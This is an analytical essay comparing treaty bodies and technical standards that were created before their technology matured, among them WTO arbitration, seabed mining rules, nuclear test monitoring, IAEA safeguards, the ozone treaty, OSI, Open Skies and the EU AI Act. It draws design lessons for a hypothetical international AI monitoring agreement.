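Three countries joined the arrangement at the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, bringing the total to 61 (Lari-Williams, *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, 2026). Cambodia joined in September, and the 62 members now account for 60.4% of world trade (The Brussels Times, *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*, 2026). China, Japan and Britain are members, but the United States and India are not. Both sides in a dispute must be members, so China can use the arrangement against the EU but not against the United States.

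The arbitrators have completed two appeals. In the frozen fries case, a panel had found that Colombia's duties on fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands broke several rules. The arbitrators issued their award in December 2022, 74 days after Colombia appealed. They upheld most of the findings but reversed one because they found the panel had been too strict about the prices Colombia used to open its investigation. In reversing it, they applied the clause on permissible readings, which American officials had long accused the Appellate Body of neglecting. Howse thinks they arguably handled this point better than the Appellate Body had.

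The other appeal, decided in July 2025, was about Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from pursuing lawsuits in other countries. Both China and the EU appealed. The arbitrators overturned the panel on the main question and found that China's policy interfered with patent rights abroad.

These awards show that a large power will sometimes accept arbitration that it may lose. They are weaker evidence of compliance, since Colombia maintains that it has carried out the first award and the EU disagrees. Two appeals in six years is also very few, given that governments appealed about 90% of the last 105 panel reports in a count that Pahis cites. Members may now appeal only when they have a serious legal point, because an appeal no longer delays a case indefinitely, or they may equally be bringing few cases against one another.

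The award on fries and the 90-day limit each met an American complaint, but the United States still argues that the arrangement repeats the Appellate Body's overreach. It also objects to paying the arbitrators from the WTO's budget. A single ruling might not have been enough to change anyone's mind, but the response supports the view that the United States now objects to compulsory judges of any kind.

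### Does the stopgap delay the repair?

India argues that a club of willing members undermines the WTO's practice of deciding by consensus, and that a club that works well would reduce the pressure on the United States to restore the Appellate Body. Lari-Williams reports that Indonesia reasoned the same way when it declined the EU's invitation to arbitrate. This is a new form of the crowding-out risk, in which the danger comes from a substitute that works.

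The record of the reform talks fits the prediction. In June 2022 ministers promised a working system by 2024. Marco Molina, a Guatemalan diplomat, led the detailed talks from early 2023 until Guatemala reportedly dismissed him a year later. Members missed the deadline, and the Yaoundé conference produced no meaningful outcome. The EU's proposed work programme for reform mentioned dispute settlement only in a footnote, which said talks should resume "when the conditions are right". Norway's ambassador Petter Ølberg, who had led the wider reform talks, said "Are we stuck? Yes" in October, according to Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026).

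But the timing counts against blaming the arrangement. The United States began its block three years before the arrangement existed and has never cited it as a reason to leave the seats empty. The participants have not lost interest in the Appellate Body either. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026), made by their ministers in March, repeats that they want a full system open to every member. The arrangement may have made the EU more patient, as its footnote suggests, but a less patient EU would have faced the same US veto. Members have resumed discussion this autumn, with sessions on arbitration, making panel reports final and access for poorer countries.

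The stopgap could also help repair the system later. The trade analyst Simon Lester suggests using it to resolve disputes for several years, then offering a version of it to a future American administration as an alternative to the Appellate Body.

The empty Appellate Body may be the greater obstacle. Howse proposed a new appeals tribunal that the United States could decline to use, as many countries decline the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Members have instead asked 102 times for the Appellate Body's seats to be filled. As long as restoring it is the official goal, governments have a reason to treat any alternative as temporary. Members hurt by the veto also still defend it in principle. Trade β Blog finds broad agreement that the WTO should keep deciding by consensus.

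### Was the court built too early?

The tools the Appellate Body needed already existed when it was created, so it was not premature in that sense. Governments had been settling trade disputes under the 1947 agreement for nearly half a century, and it needed only lawyers, a treaty and written procedures. Governments also used it heavily. Its collapse is therefore weak evidence that early institutions fail, but it is good evidence that maturity and heavy use do not protect an institution from a member that controls who staffs it.

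USTR argues, however, that the WTO's negotiators expected appeals to be rare and narrow. When they agreed to make rulings automatic, they had to guess how the judges would read the treaty. Governments that promise to obey an AI arbitrator would take a similar risk. Waiting would not have helped the WTO's founders much, because they could see how the court would behave only once it was working. They would have learned more from a trial period followed by a fresh decision on whether rulings should be automatic.

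American politics is the main rival explanation for the collapse. Even under a safer appointment rule, the United States might have refused to obey the court, as the Biden administration did when it rejected panel rulings on national security tariffs. It might also have refused to join in 1995 without a veto over judges. But the rule greatly widened the damage. A government that ignores a ruling harms the members it trades with, while this veto disabled the court for all 166 members, including Indonesia and the EU in a dispute that the United States only observed. The WTO itself still meets and employs staff, so a count of surviving organisations would show no change in 2019.

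An AI monitor has no term of office, but the parties would have to update it often as chips and models changed. If every party had to approve each new version, a government that disliked a finding could withhold approval until the old version stopped working. The parties could agree to keep the last approved version in service until they approve another, as the interim arrangement does with its arbitrators. But as with the biological weapons unit, continuing by default could also keep a faulty version in use, because any party that benefited from it could block its replacement.

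## Treaty bodies created before their technology

The WTO's court had the tools it needed from the start, but governments have also founded bodies whose technology was missing or unfinished. Four of these have lasted long enough to show what became of their early designs. They deal with deep-sea mining, nuclear tests, civilian nuclear plants and ozone-destroying chemicals.

### Rules for mines that nobody opened

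In the 1970s many governments expected companies to start mining the deep Pacific seabed within years for potato-sized nodules containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In 1978 a consortium lifted hundreds of tonnes of them in a trial. Developing countries feared that a few rich countries would take the best sites, and countries with mines on land feared a fall in metal prices. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, therefore declared these minerals the common heritage of mankind and created the International Seabed Authority to manage them.

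The drafters wrote as if mining were about to begin. They capped production with a formula based on fifteen years of growth in world nickel consumption. A miner would owe $1 million a year from the day its contract took effect, whether or not it had mined any metal. It would also have to sell its technology on request to the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would own. Member states would have to pay for the Enterprise's first mine.

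The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the convention. Metal prices then fell and the companies lost interest. In 1990 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, opened talks on repairing the rules. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*, an official history of those talks, the prospects for commercial mining had by then "receded into the next century", which the original negotiators had not expected. The talks became urgent in November 1993, when a sixtieth country ratified the convention. This meant it would enter into force within a year, with the 1982 rules intact and almost no industrial country among its members.

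The negotiators solved this in 1994 without formally amending the convention. They wrote a second treaty that nominally implements the first but prevails wherever the two conflict. The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (Centre for International Law, 1994) cancels the production limits, the forced sale of technology and the duty to fund a mine. Any state that ratified the convention afterwards accepted the new treaty automatically. A state that had already ratified could sign under a simplified procedure, and its silence for twelve months then counted as consent. Many governments also applied the new rules provisionally, so the Authority opened under them in November 1994, twenty months before they entered into force.

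This time the negotiators also agreed only on general principles for production limits, miners' payments and compensation for countries with mines on land, and left the detail until mining was close. Offices would open only as the work required them, and the secretariat would do the Enterprise's job until somebody was ready to mine.

Governments had in effect admitted that their first design came too early. Correcting it was fairly easy because the Authority had no staff or equipment yet, so the change mostly took diplomats' time. Most of the industrial countries that had stayed out joined within a few years. In the imagined AI agreement, a formula for limits on computing, written years before anyone could monitor compliance, would be a similar mistake, but much harder to correct once data centre operators had made investments based on it.

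### The unfinished mining code

The Authority has since adopted exploration rules for nodules, in 2000, and for two other kinds of deposit, in 2010 and 2012. Companies and state agencies have explored under its contracts since 2001, but the rules for mining are still unfinished. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), from a news service that covers UN environmental talks, describes delegates working on the third version of a single draft. They still disagreed about environmental costs, the rights of coastal states and how to prevent monopolies, among other things. Forty-six countries want a moratorium or a pause until scientists know more about the damage.

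The 1994 negotiators foresaw delay. Under their treaty, a state whose company plans to apply to mine can demand that the Council, the Authority's 36-member executive body, finish the rules within two years. If the Council fails, it must still consider an application and provisionally approve it under whatever norms exist. Nauru, which sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, made that demand in 2021. The Council missed the July 2023 deadline, and members still dispute whether it could reject an application.

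The negotiators faced a deadline without knowing what mining would do to the seabed. "How can we quantify what we do not yet know?" one observer asked in July. But the chair of the Authority's technical commission reported that many contractors were spending far less on exploration than they had planned, and that they blamed the lack of mining rules. The Authority therefore faces both halves of Collingridge's dilemma at once. Finishing the code now would mean guessing at the harm, but leaving it unfinished slows the exploration that would reveal the harm.

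The United States, the largest power outside the convention, has stopped waiting. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under a 1980 law that lets American companies mine in international waters. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US ocean agency, then let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), which sets out the new rule, explains that officials reserved an empty section for such a procedure in the 1980s, when it "may have been premature". This preparation cost nothing to maintain, and in 2026 the agency filled the section within about six months of proposing the text. The vast majority of the 24,441 public comments opposed the rule or the mining itself.

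Companies hold or have applied for American rights over an area equal to about half of what the Authority has designated for mining in the main nodule field, between Mexico and Hawaii. *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) adds that some of these claims overlap with areas the Authority has already contracted out or is reserving to benefit developing countries. NOAA has certified The Metals Company's application to explore, and conservation groups sued over the certification in September (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expects a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Nobody has started commercial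 seabed mining.

Eco-Business' *Deep-sea mining rules stall despite mounting urgency* reports that the Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, wanted the code finished by the end of this year, partly to make mining outside the Authority less attractive. That deadline now looks out of reach. In July many members condemned mining outside the convention, but they could not agree to ask the law of the sea tribunal for an opinion on it.

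It is unclear how much of this dispute stems from the premature design of 1982. Congress passed the American mining law two years before the convention existed. The 1994 treaty met most of President Reagan's objections and President Clinton signed it, but the Senate has never voted on joining. A better text in 1982 might have brought the United States in while Reagan was offering to support one. It might equally have failed in the Senate, where opponents object to any international control of the seabed.

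### A detection network for a treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and 35 have. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty is therefore on standby, and any one of these nine governments can keep it from taking effect.

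The signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty founded a Preparatory Commission two months after the treaty opened for signature, without waiting for the missing ratifications. The commission is now usually called the CTBTO, the initials of the future organisation. The treaty requires a working verification system on the day it takes effect, so the commission's staff had a definite technical job even without those ratifications, much as the chemical weapons inspectors had the destruction of stockpiles to oversee.

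The commission's funding rule mattered as much as its job. Every signatory pays a yearly share of the budget, whether or not it has ratified. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* lists the payment as "a legally binding obligation of membership". The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) reports a staff of 340, a 2025 budget of $139.31 million and total resources of about $3.1 billion since 1997, roughly four fifths of which went to verification. The George W. Bush administration opposed the treaty but kept paying for the monitoring network, withholding only the money for preparing on-site inspections.

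By the end of 2025 the commission had certified 293 of the 321 planned monitoring stations, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The stations detect shaking in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. They send their data to Vienna, where analysts process it and share the results with all signatories. Seismology was already mature in 1996, and scientists had tested international data exchange before then. But no modern worldwide network for low-frequency sound in the air existed, and engineers developed the automatic detectors for radioactive xenon gas mostly after the treaty was ready. The commission was therefore created somewhat before its tools were ready, and decades later the treaty that would give it full legal authority has still not entered into force.

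North Korea has tested six nuclear devices, and the test-ban treaty's monitoring network detected all of them. When the first exploded in October 2006, the network was little more than half built and the yield was probably below one kiloton. More than 20 seismic stations still recorded it, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada picked up xenon consistent with the test. Seismic data alone cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear, so stations also look for such gases. They detected none after the 2009 test, and a Japanese station detected xenon only 55 days after the 2013 test. More than 100 stations recorded the last and largest test, in September 2017.

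These were fairly easy cases, because North Korea announced its tests and national seismologists recorded them too. The commission added evidence shared by 187 signatories and controlled by no single government. Very small explosions are harder to detect, and the network may miss them. American officials have accused Russia of carrying out such explosions. Inspectors could settle the dispute by visiting the site, but the treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force.

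Building early has also meant that equipment wears out before the treaty takes effect. The commission has kept major equipment running past its expected life and postponed replacements. The annual report warns that this cannot continue, yet members have frozen the budget for 2026 and 2027 without allowing for inflation. Some governments contribute extra for station maintenance (CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions* (2025)). An AI inspectorate that bought its monitoring hardware years before a treaty took effect would have the same problem sooner, since computer chips age faster than seismometers.

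The commission may even weaken the case for ratification, because Washington and Beijing get the data without ratifying. Nobody can test this directly, and the timing gives it little support. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, when the network had barely begun and senators doubted that anyone could verify a ban. The network has since reduced that doubt somewhat, and the Senate has not voted again.

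### Inspectors who checked what they were shown

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, when the world had only a handful of nuclear power stations. Its founders expected the Agency to stockpile nuclear fuel, lend it to members and check that nobody made bombs from it. But governments sold one another reactors and fuel directly, and the stockpile stayed small. The Agency meanwhile trained scientists, wrote safety standards and promoted medical and agricultural uses of radiation, so it already had members, money and staff when governments began to want inspections.

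The Agency's first inspection rules, or safeguards, dated from 1961 and covered only small reactors. Members extended them to larger reactors and fuel plants during the 1960s, but inspectors still checked only the items a government had agreed to submit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. A committee of governments wrote a new model agreement in under a year. It could work quickly because the Agency had been inspecting plants for most of a decade.

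Inspectors under the new agreements worked like auditors. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 45 kg. It should then hold 95 kg. If the inspectors measure 94.8 kg, they ask whether measurement error could explain the missing 0.2 kg. The Agency estimates that a first bomb needs roughly 8 kg, so it tries to detect losses on that scale early enough for governments to react. A secret plant with its own supply of uranium doesn't appear in the accounts, so it creates no discrepancy for inspectors to find.

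Iraq exploited that gap. It was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly checked its declared fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre and found nothing missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter.

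The design had failed partly because inspectors lacked tools and partly because of choices made when it was negotiated. In 1971 West Germany, Japan and other countries with growing nuclear industries insisted that inspections not burden their companies or expose commercial secrets. The negotiators therefore limited routine visits to agreed points in declared plants. The 1971 agreement did allow special inspections elsewhere, but the Agency had never used that right to look for a hidden plant. Over twenty years, its practice had become narrower than the agreement required, as happened with voting under the Biological Weapons Convention.

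The repair began in 1995, when the Agency started testing dust that inspectors wiped from walls and equipment at declared sites for traces of enriched uranium. Laboratories could identify such traces by then, and the Agency's existing authority covered the method. Wider access needed new consent from governments. Under the Additional Protocol, a model agreement of 1997, governments also report uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make enrichment equipment, and inspectors can visit many more places at short notice.

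Each state must accept the protocol separately. More than 140 have, but the holdouts include some of the states that worry others most. Iran signed it and applied it provisionally from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021, but never ratified it. In the imagined AI agreement, monitors inside registered data centres could account for every chip there and still miss an unregistered centre. The founders could learn from Iraq by also requiring reports from chip factories, and by agreeing on access to unregistered sites at the start, before each government has a system it prefers.

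### Limits before the substitutes

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve consumption of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the late 1990s, before good replacements for several major uses were on the market. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. Governments also agreed to freeze consumption of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Scientists had warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1985 they reported a seasonal hole in it over Antarctica, but by 1987 they had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole.

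The limits helped to create the missing technology. Chemical companies had cut back research on substitutes in the early 1980s because nobody would pay more for them. Binding future cuts created a market for substitutes. By the early 1990s, chemical companies were producing a new coolant for cars and refrigerators, and electronics firms had found ways to clean circuit boards with water or to skip the cleaning. Companies might similarly build AI monitors if every data centre had to carry them after a set date. The comparison is limited because a new coolant only had to work, whereas governments that distrust one another would also have to trust the monitors.

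The parties knew they might have set the wrong limits, and they gave themselves an unusual way to change them. At least every four years, panels of experts review the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost. Any party can then propose an adjustment, which the secretariat circulates at least six months before the parties meet. The parties seek consensus. If they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes most developing countries and most developed ones. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after its official notification, and no parliament has to ratify it.

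The parties used the procedure quickly. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received help from a special fund. The technology panel made this possible by reporting which substitutes worked for each use and what they cost. Many of its members came from companies that made or used the chemicals, so they had the best information but also had interests to protect.

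The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to end most uses of methyl bromide, a pesticide that destroys ozone, in developed countries by 2005, but they allowed exemptions where growers had no workable alternative. American growers obtained exemptions for more than a third of their earlier consumption in the first year and received smaller ones for another decade. This suggests that industry could slow the phase-out, although the steady fall in exemptions is evidence that it did not control the process.

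An adjustment can tighten controls only on chemicals already on the Protocol's lists. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Companies replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Parties first proposed controls on hydrofluorocarbons in 2009 and agreed on an amendment in 2016, which entered into force in 2019. Under similar rules in an AI agreement, the parties could tighten a listed limit on computing power for training within a year or so, but might need a decade to cover a kind of AI development that nobody had listed.

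The world has phased out about 99% of its use of the listed chemicals, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover around 2066. The adjustment procedure was only part of the reason. It also helped that a few companies made most CFCs, that the largest of them hoped to profit from the substitutes, and that the treaty restricted trade with countries that had not joined.

### Comparing the four

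| Body | Gap between body and technology | How members revise the rules | Work in the meantime | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed Authority (1982 treaty) | No commercial mining after 44 years | An overriding treaty in 1994; the Council and Assembly adopt mining rules | Exploration contracts and environmental data | Mining code unfinished; the United States is processing applications outside it |
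| Test-ban commission (1996) | Some detectors took years to develop; treaty still not in force | Signatories set the budget and work programme; changing the entry condition is much harder | Building and running the monitoring network | Detected all six North Korean tests; cannot inspect sites |
| IAEA (1957) | Over a decade before full safeguards; nearly four before dust sampling | New methods under existing powers; new access needs each state's consent | Training, safety standards, early inspections | Missed Iraq's secret programme, then gained wider access in most countries |
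| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Roughly five years for several major substitutes | Binding adjustments for listed chemicals; ratified amendments for new ones | Cutting the uses that already had alternatives | About 99% of listed chemicals phased out |

None of the four became a hollow body, but we cannot estimate from four selected cases how often such bodies do. People remember these bodies because they lasted, and founders who failed early left less to write about. All four also had real work while they waited, so we cannot prove that the work kept them alive without comparing them to similar bodies that had none.

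The treaties differ more in how they can be revised, and the most successful, the ozone treaty, has the easiest procedure. Debre and Dijkstra did not find that flexible treaty clauses help organizations survive, but both findings can be right, because the Seabed Authority has survived without finishing its main task. The ozone treaty also had the shortest gap and an industry that could profit from the change, so its success cannot be attributed to the procedure alone.

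### Looking for a failure

The Moon Agreement of 1979 declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, as the law of the sea negotiators were doing for the seabed, but it created no organisation. Members promised only to set up rules for mining when it was "about to become feasible". The agreement has 17 members, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. When a review fell due in 1994, governments left the text unchanged. The United States has since recruited more than 50 countries to its own rival principles for using the Moon, the Artemis Accords. With no staff and no work, the agreement withered, which largely fits the pattern.

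A convention on mining in Antarctica failed even sooner. Governments spent most of the 1980s designing a commission to license mines that nobody yet knew how to run at a profit, and adopted the text in 1988. A year later Australia and France refused to ratify it, and in 1991 the same group of governments banned Antarctic mining instead. The convention never took effect, so it is poor evidence about how bodies decay. It does count against the worry that a premature design crowds out a better one, because its replacement came only three years later and the talks had given governments a detailed picture of what they were rejecting.

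The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, fits this pattern less well. Six countries founded it in 1957, when they expected nuclear fuel to be scarce, and gave its Supply Agency the exclusive right to sign fuel contracts. The expected shortage did not materialize. The founders had allowed for mistakes by requiring governments to confirm or replace the supply rules after seven years, but the governments did neither. France then argued that the rules had lapsed, and in 1971 the European Court of Justice held that they remained in force until governments agreed on new ones. Although the Agency had staff, real work and a scheduled revision, it kept rules designed for a shortage.

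The harm was small, because officials let buyers and sellers negotiate directly and send the Agency the contract to sign. The old power may even prove useful. In 2025 the European Commission proposed using the Agency's signature to restrict new contracts for Russian uranium, a purpose nobody had in mind in 1957.

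## Technical standards fixed early, and who wrote them

Euratom's supply rules outlived the shortage that inspired them because an agency kept applying them. A technical standard can outlive its purpose without any agency, because it persists in its users' equipment and habits. The log format in the imagined AI agreement would be such a standard. Governments have backed a standard of this kind early and on a very large scale at least once, in computer networking.

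### The official network that lost

In the 1970s, computers from different manufacturers could rarely exchange data. In 1977, British industry representatives asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to write common rules, a project that became Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Delegates from ten countries first met in 1978, according to *OSI*, IEEE Spectrum's history of the project. In 1984 they published a reference model that divided networking into seven layers, from copper cables up to applications such as email. Committees then spent years writing separate standards for each function.

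Governments committed to OSI before many products existed. Several European governments insisted on it for publicly funded networks, and in 1988 the US Department of Commerce ordered federal agencies to buy OSI-compliant computers after August 1990. But the US government had also funded the rival protocols, TCP/IP, which the internet still runs on. Their inventors had published them in 1974, and the Pentagon's research agency made everyone on its network switch to them on 1 January 1983.

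*The Battle Between Standards*, by Maathuis and Smit, cites figures showing that OSI products carried 2% of the traffic on multinational companies' networks in 1989 and an estimated 4% in 1991, compared with 15% and 18% for TCP/IP. By 1994 European governments had given up their OSI-only policies.

### Too early or too late?

The usual explanation is a theory of timing credited to David Clark, the MIT engineer who led the technical work on TCP/IP in the 1980s. Andrew Tanenbaum describes it in his networking textbook, in a passage that a blog reposted as *A Critique of the OSI Model and Protocols* (2014). A new subject first attracts a burst of research, and later a much larger wave of corporate investment. The best time to write a standard is the lull between them. Standards written earlier are bad because people don't yet understand the subject well, while later ones are ignored because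 companies have already spent heavily on their own methods. If the lull is short, the investment overtakes the people still writing the standard.

Tanenbaum calls this "the apocalypse of the two elephants". Clark's web page lists the phrase with the comment "I never said that", so it is safer to treat the theory as Tanenbaum's account. In a 1988 interview recorded by Pelkey (2010, *Interview of Dave Clark*), Clark did make the related point that a protocol outside any standards process can evolve quickly. Clark's example was CHAOS, a network that MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory built for itself. CHAOS became popular only at MIT, and it made MIT one of the slowest places to adopt TCP/IP. An unofficial design can therefore become entrenched too.

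In 1988 Clark also doubted whether OSI would ever displace TCP/IP, but did not rule it out. Even then, experts found the outcome hard to predict, which is a reason for caution about claiming to recognise the lull for AI monitors while it is happening.

OSI doesn't fit either of Tanenbaum's errors neatly. Its committees started early, when few people had run a large network, and finished late, when universities were already using TCP/IP and suppliers had begun to sell it. TCP/IP also dates from the 1970s, but the main difference was that its designers could learn from working networks and change the protocols as they went, while OSI's committees had to agree on paper first. Clark's *A Cloudy Crystal Ball* (1992) summed up the internet engineers' method as "rough consensus and running code".

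Timing is one of several possible explanations. Maathuis and Smit reviewed what experts wrote in trade magazines when buyers were choosing between TCP/IP and OSI, and found that most judgments favoured TCP/IP on technical and economic grounds. OSI's committees had settled disputes by including everyone's preference, so its transport layer, which moves data between computers, came in five versions. A magazine estimated in 1987 that fully testing one such protocol would take 100 million scenarios. However, reviewers rated OSI higher on security and file transfer.

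Price also mattered, because anyone could get the TCP/IP documents for almost nothing, while ISO charged for each standard. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) gives much of the credit for TCP/IP's success to start-ups such as Cisco that sold what users were asking for. Chiappa (2013), a network engineer writing on an internet history mailing list, stressed TCP/IP's head start in users, which gave it the kind of self-reinforcing lead that Arthur modelled.

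One case isn't enough to separate these causes, which also reinforced one another. But slow committees explain more of them than the starting date does, because the committees produced the compromises, delayed the products and gave TCP/IP its head start.

### What the winner locked in

OSI is therefore weak evidence for harmful lock-in, even though governments on both sides of the Atlantic had endorsed it. Maathuis and Smit conclude that the better standard won, but they also record some crowding out. The Dutch university network had built on X.25, an older telephone-company standard that OSI absorbed. To argue against the OSI-only policy, the network published measurements showing that TCP/IP ran nearly five times faster on its own than over X.25, and in 1992 it added a TCP/IP backbone. In Britain, users of the academic network quietly broke the rules.

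Network operators could abandon the official OSI standards because a working alternative, TCP/IP, was available and cheap. An official monitoring standard under an AI agreement would be harder to escape, because an inspector can't quietly bring a better monitor into another country's data centre.

TCP/IP, the winning standard, produced the clearer lock-in. It gives each connected device a 32-bit address, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. By 1992 its engineers knew that these would run out. Some of their leaders suggested considering OSI protocols as a remedy, and the members revolted and removed those leaders. The engineers defined their own replacement, IPv6, in 1996. In 2003 Maathuis and Smit expected IPv6 to solve the problem, but in 2013 it carried only about 1% of internet traffic.

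This switch was slower than the one in 1983 because by 1996 nobody had the power to impose it. In 1983 a single agency paid for the network, planned the change for several years and then stopped supporting the old protocol. Users complained, and Clark recalled that the organisers had to "legislate it", but everyone moved. Parties to an AI agreement who expect to replace a log format should therefore set the replacement date and procedure while they have few data centres to convert and can still refuse to certify those that don't comply.

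It is much clearer how early standards fail than how often they do. In *The Law of Standards*, the computer scientist John Sowa argues that standards bodies succeed when they tidy up designs already in use, and that "proactive" attempts to design whole systems from scratch have consistently failed. OSI supports the claim, but Sowa offers examples rather than a count. *The Standard Problem* (2023) observes that far more attention has gone into making standards than into researching them. Abandoned drafts leave historians little to study, and so do early standards that work smoothly.

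### Cameras written into a treaty

The Treaty on Open Skies, an arms control agreement signed in March 1992 and in force from January 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph it. The drafters permitted four kinds of sensor: still cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners and a radar that works through cloud. They also capped each sensor's resolution, at 30 centimetres for cameras. The members' Consultative Commission could approve improved equipment, but only by consensus.

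The commission's working group on sensors stopped functioning after a session in 1997. When it restarted in 2005, the aircraft still carried black-and-white film cameras with 1960s technology, according to the OSCE's *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010). No member had certified an infrared or radar system. The group ran trial flights and workshops and spent a week questioning seven camera manufacturers. In May 2010 the members adopted rules for digital cameras by revising an old decision on video. By then Kodak had stopped making two of the three films the aircraft used.

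Each new system then needed approval. Russia ran about 300 flight and ground tests of its digital equipment over three years, according to Defense Mirror's *Russia To Use Digital Video Cameras On Surveillance Flights*. The United States was the last of the 34 members to certify it, in June 2014 (TASS's *US certifies Russia’s new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights*), 22 years after the treaty was signed and four years after the rules allowed such equipment. The switch to digital took even longer for American aircraft. The War Zone's *Air Force Is Down To One Tired Old Jet* described one of the two planes as still testing digital cameras while the Trump administration was considering leaving the treaty.

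Commercial satellites meanwhile caught up with the treaty's aircraft. In 1992 none came close to the 30 centimetres the treaty allowed, and the first to sell images with one-metre detail went up in 1999. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation later put the best commercial images at 25 centimetres, slightly sharper than that limit. BITS (2018), a Berlin research group on security policy, described satellite and aircraft images as equally sharp, and noted that aircraft can fly below cloud and choose their routes. Satellites' larger advantage was convenience, because nobody had to negotiate each flight.

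The 30-centimetre limit was a political decision about how much governments would let others see, and it was still workable after a quarter of a century. The film cameras were only a method, and they became obsolete within about fifteen years. A rule for AI monitors would probably last longer if it stated what the monitor must detect and must not reveal, and left the choice of software to a technical group that meets regularly.

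The delay in replacing film was partly due to neglect, since the group's idle years mostly came before the treaty was in force. But the approval rule also created a risk. In September 2018, experts from 22 members inspected a new Russian aircraft, and the American delegation refused, without giving a reason, to sign the result (The Moscow Times' *U.S. Denies Russian Plane Permission for Reconnaissance Flights, Official Says* (2018)). Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* reports that Washington certified the aircraft on 24 September, after further technical consultation. The treaty broke down for reasons other than the old cameras. The United States left in November 2020, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia left in 2021.

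### European duties that came due before their standards

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the closest parallel to the imagined agreement, because legislators set dates for duties that depended on unwritten standards. The strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to assess whether a person is creditworthy. The Act states these duties broadly, and European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

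In May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards. A Council of the European Union presentation lists a first deadline of April 2025 and a second of August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to begin.

| Step | Original date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC deliver the standards | April 2025 | August 2026 |
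| Duties start for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties start for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

CEN and CENELEC adopted the first of the standards, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026, about 15 months after the original deadline, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A standard brings the legal benefit only after the European Commission reviews it against the Act and publishes its reference. A summer listing in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still marked EN 18286 as not harmonised.

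Smith, whose newsletter follows the committee's work, attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, the standards bodies' limited resources, the need for consensus in a large committee, and the lack of any counterpart in existing international standards for some of the Act's requirements. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that an ISO standard usually takes about three years, so the committee was unlikely to meet its first deadline, which was less than two years after the request.

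The EU therefore changed the law with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun (Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the standards and guidelines before they had to comply.

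Much of the Act was not postponed. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* lists the bans on certain uses of AI and the duties on general-purpose models among the rules that still apply. The requirement to watermark AI-generated content was delayed by only four months, to 2 December 2026 (Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*).

Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* describes an earlier version of the amendment, under which the duties would have started after a transition period once the standards and related specifications were in place, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems. The final law dropped the condition and kept the latest date. Companies now have a date to plan for, but the remaining standards may not be ready by then.

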